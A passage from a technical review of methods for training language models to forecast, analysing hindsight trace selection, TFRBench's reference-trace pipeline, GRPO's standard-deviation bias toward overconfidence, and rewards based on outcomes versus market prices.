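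The trained models also made more extreme forecasts. DeepSeek-R1's forecasts came within about 22 percentage points of the outcome (a Brier score below 0.05) on 33 percent of questions, up from 23 percent. They missed by more than 71 points (a Brier score above 0.5) on 8.5 percent, up from 7.5 percent. Phi-4 changed in the same way. Better reasoning could explain this pattern, but so could original forecasts that were too close to 50 percent and training that only taught the models to push every forecast toward 0 or 1. A simple test that would help distinguish these explanations is to stretch the original model's probabilities away from 50 percent, using a fixed formula fitted on the training questions, and measure how much of the trained model's advantage remains.

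The choice of dates also casts doubt on these results. The researchers collected news from 14 days before each question resolved, and the prompt included both the current date and the question's closing date. Halawi and colleagues warn against choosing dates this way. A question such as "Will the launch happen by December 31?" resolves early only if the answer is yes. If the simulated date is October 1 and the closing date is the original deadline, the gap suggests that the event is about to happen. A model trained on outcomes could learn this shortcut, which would work equally well on the test questions. The control doesn't rule this out, because a model trained on random winners could not learn the shortcut. How much this matters depends on how many questions had such deadlines and which closing date the prompt gave.

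### Using the outcome as a filter or as a hint

Researchers can also show a model the outcome and ask it to write reasoning that leads there, instead of selecting traces by the outcome. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Rethinking Post-Training Recipes for Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting*. They trained a small language model, Gemma-3-4B, to revise the forecasts of TimesFM-2.5, a time-series foundation model, using calendars, events and other text. A larger model wrote the training traces. They tried three kinds of training data and measured the squared error on later periods as a fraction of the error of the naive seasonal forecast.

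Training the small model to output the observed values directly gave an error of 1.266. Training it on traces written by a model that had seen the outcome gave 0.748. Training it on traces written without the outcome, and kept only if their forecast beat the foundation model's, gave 0.716. Only the filtered traces improved on the foundation model alone, which scored 0.729. The differences among these last three errors are small, but the result makes sense. A model that has seen demand fall can give a reason for the fall whether or not it was predictable, so a model trained on such traces learns to make confident claims about changes it could not have foreseen.

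### How TFRBench builds its reference traces

The most elaborate use of hindsight selection so far is in a benchmark. Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *TFRBench*, wanted to grade the reasoning that models give for time-series forecasts, and needed good traces to compare it with. They generated these for ten datasets, including solar power, electricity use, taxi trips and share prices. Several copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, each with its own instructions, carry out the work:

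1. A search agent looks for holidays, storms, company results and similar events, both in the history and in the period to be forecast.
2. A reasoning agent drafts a plan and lists its assumptions, and the search agent checks them on the web. The reasoning agent then corrects its plan, with instructions not to mention that it had ever been wrong.
3. The reasoning agent writes several final traces in parallel, each covering the trend, the seasonal pattern and the effects of events.
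4. A forecasting agent converts each trace into numbers. It doesn't see the outcome, and its randomness is set to zero, so differences between the forecasts should come from the traces.
5. The software computes each forecast's MASE from the outcome. A verification agent scores the match between trace and forecast from 1 to 5, under a rubric that also takes the MASE into account. The candidate with the best combined score wins.
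6. If the winner's MASE is 1 or more, the verification agent writes advice, and the process starts again. It stops after three loops at most.
7. A summary agent shortens the winning trace, and the software checks that a forecast made from the summary alone is still accurate.

A trace enters the benchmark only if its MASE is below 1 and its consistency score is at least 4. This filter discarded 86,951 of 103,660 candidates, or 83.9 percent. The rate ranged from 61 percent on grocery sales to 95 percent on electricity and taxi trips. These rates are weaker evidence of rigor than Ahamed and colleagues take them to be, because the pipeline made more than ten candidates for each stretch of data and only one had to pass. By their own sample counts, 5,379 of 9,819 stretches, or 55 percent, ended up in the benchmark.

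The same counts explain one of the paper's main results. Prompting a model with the new traces raised the share of forecasts with a MASE below 1 from 40.2 to 56.6 percent, averaged over the datasets. The average share of stretches that made it into the benchmark is also 56.6 percent. The figures for individual datasets match too. For solar, 193 of the 274 stretches passed the filter, or 70.4 percent, which is also the reported success rate. The paper therefore appears to compare one direct forecast with the best of many, chosen with knowledge of the outcome. A fairer comparison would give direct forecasting the same number of attempts and also keep the best.

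### Events that no forecaster could have known

The search in step 1 deliberately covers the period being forecast. In one sample trace, for solar power in Alabama, the plan cuts output on April 7 and 8, 2006, to between 10 and 30 percent of normal because of a tornado outbreak. The history ends in March, when nobody could have known about those storms. Ahamed and colleagues argue that a reference trace without the real causes would have to attribute explainable changes to noise. That argument is reasonable if the aim is to explain a series after the fact, but training a model on traces that use future events would teach it to assert things it cannot know when it makes a forecast.

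The models under evaluation are given only the history, so the references may beat them unfairly. To test this, Ahamed and colleagues gave baseline models the future events in 100 cases. The average MASE fell from 1.78 to 1.76, and the average reasoning-quality score rose from 3.08 to 3.11. They conclude that knowing the future contributed little to the reference traces.

The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that these models make little use of future events when given them. The pipeline can make more use of them because it generates many traces and then uses the outcome to identify the one with the correct estimate of the tornado's effect. The average effect can also look small because large effects in opposite directions cancel out. Elsewhere in the paper, asking models to search for past events and predict coming ones cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's MASE on electricity from 2.85 to 1.33,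 but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's on computer workloads from 1.12 to 5.46. The direct test would be to rerun the whole pipeline without future events and count how many stretches still pass.

Nor does the filter ensure that the events in a trace had any effect. The grocery data come from a shop in Italy. A sample trace for its pasta sales predicts panic buying before an American tornado outbreak in May 2015, then almost no sales for six days, and extra demand for pasta salad on Memorial Day and Independence Day. A forecast of 96 days can survive several such mistakes and still beat the naive method, provided it gets the weekly pattern right. (The tendency of models to invent causes like these, and what it does to accuracy, comes up again below.)

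### Does the feedback correct errors, or does it only allow more attempts?

Ahamed and colleagues claim that the advice in step 6 corrects errors systematically. Their main evidence is that the success rate on the solar data rose with the number of loops, from 39.1 percent with one loop to 70.4 percent with three and 88.0 percent with six. They argue that the rate would fluctuate or level off early if the model were guessing.

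A stretch counts as a success once any attempt passes, so more attempts produce more successes even if the model learns nothing between them. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability 0.391, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − 0.609^k, or 77 percent for three attempts and 95 percent for six. Both are higher than the success rates with feedback.

This doesn't show that the feedback is useless, because some series are harder than others. The easy ones succeed at once, and the later loops work mainly on the hard ones, where a blind retry would succeed less often than 39 percent of the time. Suppose that half the stretches succeed on 58 percent of attempts and the other half on 20 percent. Blind retries would then give almost the same figures as TFRBench:

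| Loops | Success rate in TFRBench | Blind retries, all series equally hard | Blind retries, half easier and half harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.1% | 39% | 39% |
| 3 | 70.4% | 77% | 71% |
| 6 | 88.0% | 95% | 87% |

If difficulty varied more, blind retries would succeed less often, which would leave room for feedback to have a real effect. The success rates alone are not enough to tell which is the case.

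The paper's other evidence has the same gap. Between 6.5 and 52.4 percent of initial failures, depending on the dataset, eventually passed, but some would have passed on a second try without any advice. Ahamed and colleagues also plot a steady fall in error over three loops for a "success cohort", but they define this cohort as the samples that improved between the first loop and the third, so the error had to fall.

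Rerunning the pipeline with the same events, number of candidates and selection, but with the advice left blank or taken from an unrelated series, would show whether the advice helps. It does if the success rate after three loops is higher with the real advice.

Even then, the advice might work partly by leaking the outcome. The verification agent sees the failed forecast and its MASE, and can use the history to work out the average error in original units. With a single number, if the grid operator's model forecast 42.3 gigawatts and missed by 0.7, the outcome could only be 41.6 or 43.0. An average error over 96 days reveals far less, but the agent can still use it to tell whether the last change was in the right direction. A third run, in which the agent writes its advice without seeing the MASE, would measure how much of the gain depends on this leak.

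### Why picking winners teaches overconfidence

Halawi and colleagues' worry about overconfidence applies to every method in this section. Suppose that the true chance of demand passing 55 gigawatts is 70 percent, and that the model has written two candidates, one forecasting 0.7 and the other 0.95. Their Brier scores are:

| | Forecast of 0.7 | Forecast of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand passes 55 gigawatts (70% of the time) | 0.09 | 0.0025 |
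| It does not (30% of the time) | 0.49 | 0.9025 |
| Expected score | 0.21 | 0.2725 |

The forecast of 0.95 scores worse on average than the correct answer, but it scores better on 70 percent of questions. A method that records only which forecast scored better will rank 0.95 above the correct answer more than twice as often as below it, and will train the model accordingly. The Brier score discourages overconfidence by penalizing large misses heavily, as Turtel and colleagues note, but their ranking uses only the order of the two forecasts, so the size of the penalty doesn't affect training.

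Sampling more candidates makes things worse. With forecasts of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95, the winner is always 0.95 if the event happens and 0.5 if it doesn't, so the correct forecast, 0.7, is never chosen. A model that learned to reproduce the winners would forecast 0.95 about 70 percent of the time and 0.5 otherwise, for an expected Brier score of about 0.27.

When the forecast is a quantity, training a model on the candidates closest to the outcome makes its answers more spread out. In the earlier example, the outcome is 0 with probability 0.6 or 2 with probability 0.4. If the candidates are 0, 0.8 and 2, the mean, 0.8, is never the closest. A model trained on the closest candidates would answer 0 or 2 in the same proportions as the outcomes, and its expected squared error would be 1.92, twice that of the mean. Averaging many of its answers would bring the forecast back to 0.8, so a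 model trained this way is better used as a source of samples than for single forecasts.

Researchers in reinforcement learning ran into this problem earlier. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) examines agents that learn by imitating episodes with good results. In one test, the agent plays Connect Four against an opponent that plays perfectly except for a small chance of failing to block the rightmost column. A player can guarantee a win by playing well, or gamble on a quicker win by stacking that column. An agent that imitated the quickest wins would learn to stack the column, because it would see only the games in which the gamble worked.

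Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that keeping only the winner has a cost in practice too. They had five traces for each training example and tried several ways of choosing among them. As before, the error is relative to the naive forecast's:

| Traces kept for each example | Squared error | Training text (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| The best, if it beat the foundation model | 0.716 | 12.4 |
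| Three at random | 0.684 | 53.6 |
| Up to three that beat the foundation model | 0.665 | 32.6 |
| All that beat the foundation model | 0.665 | 47.2 |

The model learned more from three random traces than from the single best one, a difference of 0.032. The three random traces also contained four times as much text, so the advantage may come from quantity as well as variety. Selecting traces by outcome does help, since the best three did better than three random ones despite containing less text, but the gain was smaller, at 0.019.

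### What the filter does to the mix of questions

Selection also changes which questions remain in the training data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether fine-tuning another model on a given dataset would make it misbehave. In one version they kept only traces with a Brier score below 0.25, which means forecasts on the right side of 50 percent. Misbehavior was uncommon, and a model that rarely forecasts above 50 percent will seldom produce a passing trace when the answer is yes. Suppose a quarter of questions resolve yes, and the model produces a passing trace for all the noes but only 40 percent of the yeses. The share of yeses in the training data then drops from 25 to about 12 percent, and the model learns that the event is about half as common as it is.

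For time series, keeping only reasoning that improved the forecast removes the difficult questions. In Liu and colleagues' data, all five revisions beat the foundation model in 35 percent of cases, and none did in 29 percent. When they trained only on cases where at least four revisions had succeeded, the worst 1 percent of test cases had errors of 3.7 or more, compared with 2.6 for the foundation model. Training on every case with at least one success lowered this threshold to 1.8. Cases where every revision failed can also teach the model when to leave a forecast unchanged. For these, Liu and colleagues added a trace stating that the text does not justify a change, followed by the foundation model's original forecast. This lowered the threshold to 1.7 and the average error from 0.665 to 0.650.

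### Making the selection less dependent on luck

The most direct remedy is to judge a way of reasoning on many questions before training on it. In the example above, the forecaster that always says 0.95 gains 0.0875 on each yes and loses 0.4125 on each no, so it gains overall only if more than 82.5 percent of the events happen. The chance of that is 70 percent on one question, 15 percent over 10 independent questions, and 2 percent over 50. The grid operator could test a habit such as "lower the forecast by 4 percent for a public holiday" by comparing all the traces that use it with all those that don't, over every holiday in several years. The difficulty is recognizing the same habit when its wording differs between traces.

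A margin is easier to apply. *BALAR* (2026), which trains a model to choose informative questions, keeps a pair only if the two scores differ by at least 0.01. In forecasting, a margin removes pairs such as 4 percent against 8 percent, where the order means little. It can also introduce bias. A margin of 0.1 in Brier score would keep the pair of forecasts 0.7 and 0.95 only when the event didn't happen, so the model would always learn to prefer 0.7. That preference is right if the true probability is 0.7, but it makes the model too cautious if the true probability is 0.95.

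Weighting each pair by the difference in score avoids this. The forecast of 0.95 is then favored with a weight of 0.0875 on 70 percent of questions, and 0.7 is favored with a weight of 0.4125 on the other 30 percent. On average, this favors 0.7 by 0.0625, which is the difference between the two expected Brier scores. DPO can use such weights. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* already multiplies each pair's loss by a weight, although that weight measures how much new material the winning trace contains.

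The last remedy is to average over similar questions. If 70 of 100 comparable events happened, we can score a candidate against 0.7 instead of the event's own outcome of 0 or 1. The squared error is then 0 for a forecast of 0.7 and 0.0625 for 0.95, whether or not the event happened. If the group is too small, the average is noisy, and if it is too broad, scoring against it penalizes a forecaster for noticing what makes one event different. Halawi and colleagues do something similar when they blend each forecast with the crowd's, with the crowd prediction in place of the group average.

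## Training by reinforcement on outcome scores

Reinforcement learning trains on all the candidates, whereas hindsight selection discards some of them. The model writes several candidates for a question, and the software scores their forecasts against the outcome. A small update then makes each candidate more or less likely, depending on how much better or worse it scored than the others. The updated model writes the candidates for the next question, so the training data change as the model does.

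### One training step

Suppose the grid operator trains on a past week and asks whether demand will pass 55 gigawatts. The model writes four candidates, with forecasts of 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95, and demand did pass 55 gigawatts. If the reward is the negative Brier score, the candidates earn −0.36, −0.16, −0.09 and −0.0025, an average of −0.153. A candidate's advantage is its reward minus the average of its group:

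A(i) = r(i) − [r(1) + … + r(G)] / G

Here r(i) is the reward of candidate i and G is the number of candidates. If the true chance was 70 percent, the advantages are:

| Forecast | Advantage if demand passes 55 gigawatts | Advantage if it does not | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.207 | +0.318 | −0.049 |
| 0.6 | −0.007 | +0.118 | +0.031 |
| 0.7 | +0.063 | −0.012 | +0.041 |
| 0.95 | +0.151 | −0.424 | −0.022 |

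This week's update favors 0.95 the most. Over many similar weeks, the updates favor 0.7, which is the correct forecast.

To make the update, the software adjusts the model's weights in the direction that increases

Σ A(i) · log π(s(i)), summed over the G candidates,

where π(s(i)) is the probability the model gives to the whole text of candidate i. That logarithm is a sum over tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model writes one at a time. A positive advantage therefore raises the probability of every token in the candidate, and a negative one lowers it.

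Subtracting the average reward reduces noise. Brier rewards are never positive, so without this step every update would make all four candidates less likely, some more than others. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that the subtraction preserves the direction of the average update but shrinks it by a factor of (G − 1)/G, because each candidate's own reward is included in the average. With four candidates, the factor is three quarters, which does no harm.

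Other algorithms differ mainly in what they subtract from the reward. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other candidates, and PPO subtracts the reward predicted by a second model, which it also trains. In their Polymarket study, Turtel and colleagues used ReMax, which they describe as subtracting a learned baseline from each reward.

Many versions also limit how much training can change the model. Clipping caps the effect of any token whose probability has changed by more than a set amount, such as 20 percent, since the model wrote the candidates. A KL penalty lowers the objective as the model drifts from a reference copy. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the KL penalty because it makes the model trade forecast quality against similarity to the reference.

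### Every token gets the same credit

The forecast of 0.95 received an advantage of +0.151. The method treats the full response as a single action, as Bereket and Leskovec put it, so the update applies that same advantage to the candidate's reading of the weather forecast, any mistake it made about the calendar, and sentences irrelevant to its prediction.

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) includes a trace from a model that searches the web before it forecasts. The question, with a cutoff of June 11, 2026, was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30. Using old information, the model lowered its estimate from 15 to 8 percent over several turns, then raised it to 75 percent after finding a report of current negotiations. It submitted 20 percent after identifying that the talks went through mediators and that the question required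 Trump to attend in person. No meeting took place, so the forecast earned a good Brier score of 0.04. This example comes from an evaluation, but if it had been a training candidate that beat its group, the update would have reinforced the outdated searches and the jump to 75 percent as strongly as the careful reading of the rules.

Over many questions, some of this cancels out. A sentence that appears equally often in good and bad candidates goes up about as often as it goes down. But training will also reinforce a habit that merely accompanies good forecasts, and nothing in the reward requires the number to follow from the trace. (A later section takes up that problem.)

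In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a model to forecast the winner of American football games in progress, and found that rewarding single outcomes corrupted its reasoning. One of their remedies is a gradient mask, which excludes the reasoning tokens from the update. The masked model's forecasts still followed from its reasoning. However, the mask also prevents the model from learning from outcomes how to reason better, so it can only learn to draw a better forecast from the reasoning it already produces.

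### Why dividing by the standard deviation causes overconfidence

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This keeps the updates about the same size on every question, but it removes information that the Brier score depends on.

In the earlier example, the forecasts are 0.7 and 0.95, and the true chance is 70 percent. If the event happens, 0.95 scores better by 0.0875, so the advantages are +0.044 for 0.95 and −0.044 for 0.7. If it doesn't happen, 0.95 scores worse by 0.4125, and the advantages are −0.206 and +0.206. The standard deviation of two numbers is half the distance between them, so dividing by it gives the better-scoring forecast +1 and the other −1 in both cases. The overconfident forecast's average advantage is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, compared with −0.031 without the division. With two candidates, standard GRPO therefore has the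 same flaw as ranking pairs by outcome, because only the order of the scores counts.

Larger groups retain some information about the margin, but the bias remains. For the four candidates above, the division gives:

| Forecast | Divided advantage if demand passes 55 gigawatts | Divided advantage if it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −1.57 | +1.17 | −0.75 |
| 0.6 | −0.05 | +0.43 | +0.09 |
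| 0.7 | +0.48 | −0.04 | +0.32 |
| 0.95 | +1.14 | −1.56 | +0.33 |

The forecast of 0.95 has gone from a negative average advantage to the highest of the four.

The bias gets worse as the candidates converge. Suppose all the forecasts are close to some value c. If the event happens, a forecast slightly above the others earns slightly more, and its divided advantage is roughly its distance above the group average in standard deviations. If the event doesn't happen, the advantage is the same number with a minus sign. The division cancels the difference between the Brier score's heavy penalty for a miss from 0.9 and its much smaller reward for a hit. If the true probability is q, the average upward push is proportional to q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. This is positive whenever q is above one half, regardless of c, so the forecasts rise to the top of the scale. Absolute error has the same effect on probabilities,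 as shown earlier.

Bereket and Leskovec reach the same conclusion in a different way. When forecasts cluster above 50 percent, rewards within the group vary more if the event does not happen. Dividing by that spread therefore shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the gain from it. In their calculations, the bias is negligible when the model's forecasts are spread evenly over the scale, but it appears as the forecasts concentrate, even around the true probability.

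### Experiments with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec tested this first on artificial data. They assigned 10,000 questions to 20 categories, gave each category a random true probability, and trained a minimal model to pick a forecast between 1 and 99 percent for each category. The reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. They measured expected calibration error (ECE) by grouping forecasts into ten bins and averaging the gap between the mean forecast and the frequency of the event in each bin. The ECE was 0.239 with standard GRPO and 0.002 without the division. Standard GRPO had pushed every forecast to one end of the scale or the other. This is enough to explain its ECE, because always answering 1 or 99 percent produces an ECE of 0.24 if the true probabilities are spread evenly.

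Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to predict whether suppressing a given gene would have a strong effect on a cell. Standard GRPO, which includes the division, had an ECE of 0.292. Without the division the ECE was 0.036, and PPO and RLOO did about as well. All four methods were right about equally often when a forecast above 50 percent counted as a yes, so the division damaged the probabilities but barely affected the yes-or-no answers. Stopping standard GRPO earlier would probably have produced a smaller gap, because its validation reward began to fall early and they deliberately evaluated it at a late stage to see where it would end up.

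Turtel and colleagues found the same thing on Polymarket questions. After training with standard GRPO, 39.3 percent of forecasts were below 10 percent or above 90 percent, and many were exactly 0 or 100 percent. Without the division, 7.9 percent were in those ranges.

Most later work dropped the division by the standard deviation. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* uses Dr. GRPO, a published variant that omits it. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* omits it for a further reason: when all the candidates score almost the same, dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies trivial differences. Afifi and colleagues say only that they use GRPO. Levy had not removed the division in his experiments.

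### Results on yes-or-no questions

The Polymarket study remains the most detailed. Turtel and colleagues trained a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 real questions, and then on a larger set that added automatically generated ones (90,000 or 100,000, since the paper gives both figures). They tested it on 1,265 later questions, counting an unreadable answer as a forecast of 50 percent. With the real questions alone, ReMax gave the best results of the methods they tried, with a Brier score of 0.199. The results with the larger set were:

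| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The ReMax system was significantly more accurate than o1, a much larger model, but significantly less accurate than the market. Some of its improvement probably came from combining seven forecasts, since averaging usually helps a noisy forecaster with or without training. The paper doesn't report results for seven combined forecasts from the original model, which would have separated the effect of averaging from the effect of training.

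Turtel and colleagues also simulated trading. For each question, the model bought one share of "yes" if its forecast was above the market price and one share of "no" if it was below, paying an extra cent for costs. ReMax made $52 on shares costing $433, and o1 made $39. A forecaster can be less accurate than the market overall and still profit if it is on the right side of the price often enough, so these results need not contradict the Brier scores. The profit came almost entirely from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents.

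The totals also imply that the average share cost 34 cents and that 38 percent of the shares paid off, so the model mostly bought the side that the market priced as less likely. Turtel and colleagues compare ReMax only with other language models, all of which made money, including the untrained one. A natural comparison would be always buying the cheaper side, which needs no forecasting skill. Until someone runs that comparison, the profit is weak evidence that the model learned anything in training that market prices didn't already reflect.

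In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions drawn from news events and tested it on 965 others. The training runs differed only in the reward, which was one of five proper scoring rules. Two of these, the beta scores, are related to the Brier score, but Beta(2,8) puts more weight on low probabilities and Beta(8,8) on those near 50 percent. AUC is the chance that a question resolving yes gets a higher forecast than one resolving no.

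| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUC | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

Training with any of the five rewards improved on the original model. The top four are too close to rank, given that the main comparison trained only one model for each. Beta(8,8) did worst, probably because only about 27 percent of training questions resolved yes. Many good forecasts are therefore low, where this score barely changes. Longer traces didn't lead to better forecasts, and the model that wrote the most was the least accurate of the five.

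Calibration improved much more than the AUC, which rose from 0.725 to 0.751. After training, the models gave low probabilities more often, so much of the gain could come from learning that most of these events don't happen. One could test this by adjusting the original model's probabilities with a fixed formula, as suggested earlier for the models trained on pairs. A formula that preserves the order of the forecasts can't change the AUC, so the rise in AUC is the better evidence of improved judgment.

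### Results with research and open-ended answers

How much a model can learn depends partly on the evidence it is given. Mantic's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026) describes training the same GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions, each with a research summary prepared in advance. Mantic, which builds forecasting systems, had the model describe several scenarios for when an event might occur, then computed the probability from them. On a scale where answering 50 percent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model improved from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models tested. The typical probability it gave to what happened rose from 65 to 69 percent. Without the research and the scenario tool, training raised the score by 3 points instead of 7.

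The training questions, however, run to December 2025, while the test questions come from a tournament in the second quarter of that year. The model may therefore have learned from later outcomes how some events from the test period developed. The general-purpose models it narrowly beat could not have done this, because Mantic chose ones whose training data ended before the tournament began.

Afifi and colleagues had the model do research during training, so the reward also affects what it searches for. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 Polymarket questions, with eight candidates for each. They hid the price from the model and filtered out pages with information from after the forecast date. On 265 test questions, the trained model's Brier score was 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 and higher scores for three other leading models. A difference of 0.002 on 265 questions is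 well within noise, though Afifi and colleagues present the result as beating the frontier. Answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.250, better than any of the five models.

The model's behavior changed more clearly. The share of questions it answered rose from 79 to nearly 100 percent, its ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and its searches per question fell from 3.8 to 2.25. Afifi and colleagues interpret the drop in searches as discipline. The drop could also be a sensible response to a poor search tool, since several searches in their sample traces return nothing and the filter blocks several pages. A model trained this way might search too little when given a tool that works.

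*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* trains a model mostly on questions that ask for a name or a place, such as who will become Ukraine's prime minister, because bad reasoning can reach the right answer to a yes-or-no question by luck. The model gives an answer and the probability, p, that the answer is right. A language model generated the questions from 248,321 news articles, and filtering left 52,183. Filtering mattered because training on 30,000 questions that could still reveal their answers made the model worse at forecasting.

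The study compared three rewards. Rewarding only correct answers ruined calibration. A Brier-style reward, which gives 1 − (1 − p)² for a correct answer with stated probability p and −p² for a wrong one, led the model to answer "Unknown" with a probability near zero in about 40 percent of samples. This happened because a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right, reported at 10 percent, earns only 0.01 on average, while "Unknown" at zero probability earns 0. The third reward adds one point to the Brier-style reward for a correct answer, which raises the guess's average to 0.11. With this reward, the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4 percent and accuracy improved. The final model, with 8 billion parameters, had a better Brier-style score than GPT-OSS-120B on 302 later questions. Training only on open-ended questions did not improve yes-or-no forecasts, so the final mix also included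 2,000 yes-or-no questions.

### Quantities and series

The same training step works for numerical forecasts. Suppose four of the grid operator's candidates forecast average demand of 41.2, 42.3, 44.6 and 47.0 gigawatts, and the outcome is 43.0. With negative squared error as the reward, their advantages are about +2.3, +5.1, +3.0 and −10.4. The one bad forecast lowers the average reward so much that the other three get positive advantages, including two that missed by more than 1.5 gigawatts. Bounding the error, as discussed above, limits this effect.

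The division changes the target here too. For the earlier quantity, which is 0 with probability 0.6 or 2 with probability 0.4, forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9 are equally far from the mean of 0.8. They have the same expected squared error, so without the division neither gains on average. With it, the forecast closer to the outcome gets +1 and the other gets −1. The forecast of 0.7 is closer 60 percent of the time, so it gains 0.2 on average, and training pulls the forecasts below the mean. By the same argument as for probabilities, a tight group of forecasts drifts toward the median, whatever function of the error the reward uses. This is far less harmful than for events, because the median of a quantity is often a reasonable forecast, while the median of a yes-or-no outcome is always 0 or 1.

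The credit problem is worse when the model forecasts a whole series. Zhou and colleagues' reward has several parts, and Time-GRPO, which Koa and colleagues used for stock-price forecasts, covers several days, but each candidate still gets a single score. If a trace gets the weekdays right and the weekend badly wrong, the update treats its reasoning about both the same way. The software could score each day separately, but it would also have to identify which sentences led to which day's value.

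There is little direct evidence on whether training helps more with quantities than with events. *scaffolding vs reinforcement finetuning for ai forecasting* compares a simple baseline with a more complex bot, built on a version of OpenAI's o4-mini trained by reinforcement learning, in a forecasting tournament. The trained bot did better than the baseline on numeric questions (14.59 against 9.25) but worse on yes-or-no questions (−0.7 against 2.4). The sample was small, and the trained bot also used several cooperating agents, so the training may not explain these differences.

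### Too few outcomes, and too late

A candidate can be thousands of tokens long but receives only one score. Sampling more candidates for a question provides more text to compare, but they all share the same outcome. Afifi and colleagues' run had about 17,000 candidates but only about 2,100 outcomes.

With fewer outcomes, the model can learn only larger distinctions between probabilities, because close forecasts take more questions to tell apart. When the true chance is 70 percent, the average gap in Brier score between forecasts of 0.7 and 0.95 reaches twice its standard error after about 54 independent questions. For forecasts of 0.7 and 0.8, that takes about 340 questions. The grid operator gets 52 weekly outcomes a year, which is enough to correct gross overconfidence but not to make small corrections to the forecast probabilities.

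Researchers generate questions from old news to get more outcomes. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, train on events that have already resolved, so they don't have to wait for rewards. With live questions, training would have changed the model by the time a reward arrived, and the candidate being rewarded might no longer resemble what the model writes.

In the Polymarket study, repeated passes over the questions led the model to memorize outcomes, so Turtel and colleagues presented each question only once, in order of date. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* found no notable difference between date order and random order, which suggests that repetition caused the problem.

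### Market prices as a less noisy reward

Some questions have a market price, m, on the day of the forecast. A forecast p can be scored against this price instead of the outcome, with a reward such as −(p − m)². This reward is available immediately and avoids the randomness of the outcome. However, the forecast that maximizes it is the market price, even when that price is wrong.

Accepting some error in market prices to avoid the noise in outcomes can still be worthwhile. Suppose the true chance is 70 percent and the market price implies 75 percent. The price has a squared error of 0.0025, while a single outcome has a variance of 0.21, so the average of 84 comparable outcomes would be as accurate as that one price. Adding more outcomes keeps reducing the noise, but an error shared by all the prices remains however many are used.

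Levy used reinforcement learning to train models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on news summaries for the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume. The reward was the negative cross-entropy between the forecast and the market price, which gives a score of −0.69 for answering 50 percent every time. The smallest model improved from −1.66 to about −0.42, and the larger ones from about −1 to between −0.3 and −0.4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model, scored −0.62 with the same summaries. The trained models therefore estimated prices better than Claude did, although much of their improvement only brought them up to the score of a constant 50 percent forecast.

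When Levy trained on real outcomes instead, the models ended up answering 50 percent to every question. He concludes that outcomes are too noisy for training at this scale. The comparison isn't a fair test, because the outcome-based runs also used different questions, required the models to look things up in old versions of Wikipedia, and kept the division by the standard deviation.

*we should be scaling rl on forecasting* describes a project that switched from training on Polymarket prices to training on real resolutions. Training on prices was easier to keep stable, but it introduced limits and biases. Improvement came more easily after the switch, but the project also gained a better research environment and larger models around the same time, so the new reward may not be the reason.

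Including a market price in the input can also affect scores more than training does. Afifi and colleagues found that when models could see the price, every model's forecasts moved toward it. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.186 to 0.215, compared with 0.189 for the market, and no model reliably beat the market. Hiding the price worsened scores by 0.04 to 0.075, several times the largest training effect they measured.

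Past frequencies can sometimes stand in for a market where none exists. Singh and colleagues replaced each football result with the share of past games won from a similar position. A 7-billion-parameter model then became as well calibrated as the betting market when it answered without written reasoning. However, a simple table of past results reached the same Brier score, so the model may have learned little more than the table contains. The method also needs thousands of comparable situations, which are available in football but not in politics.

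### Collapse and guardrails

Reinforcement learning can also make a model's output incoherent. After Turtel and colleagues removed the division, extreme forecasts became rarer, but some traces switched between English and Chinese or broke into fragments. Large errors now produced large updates, and the Brier reward, which depends only on the final number, did not penalize incoherence in the rest of the text.

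The researchers added guardrails: a length limit, a rule for stopping training early, and deductions for foreign-language passages, random text and missing explanations. With these in place, training on the larger question set produced fewer garbled answers, though some remained. Of the forecasts, 13.1 percent were below 10 percent or above 90 percent. The researchers introduced the guardrails and the larger question set together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

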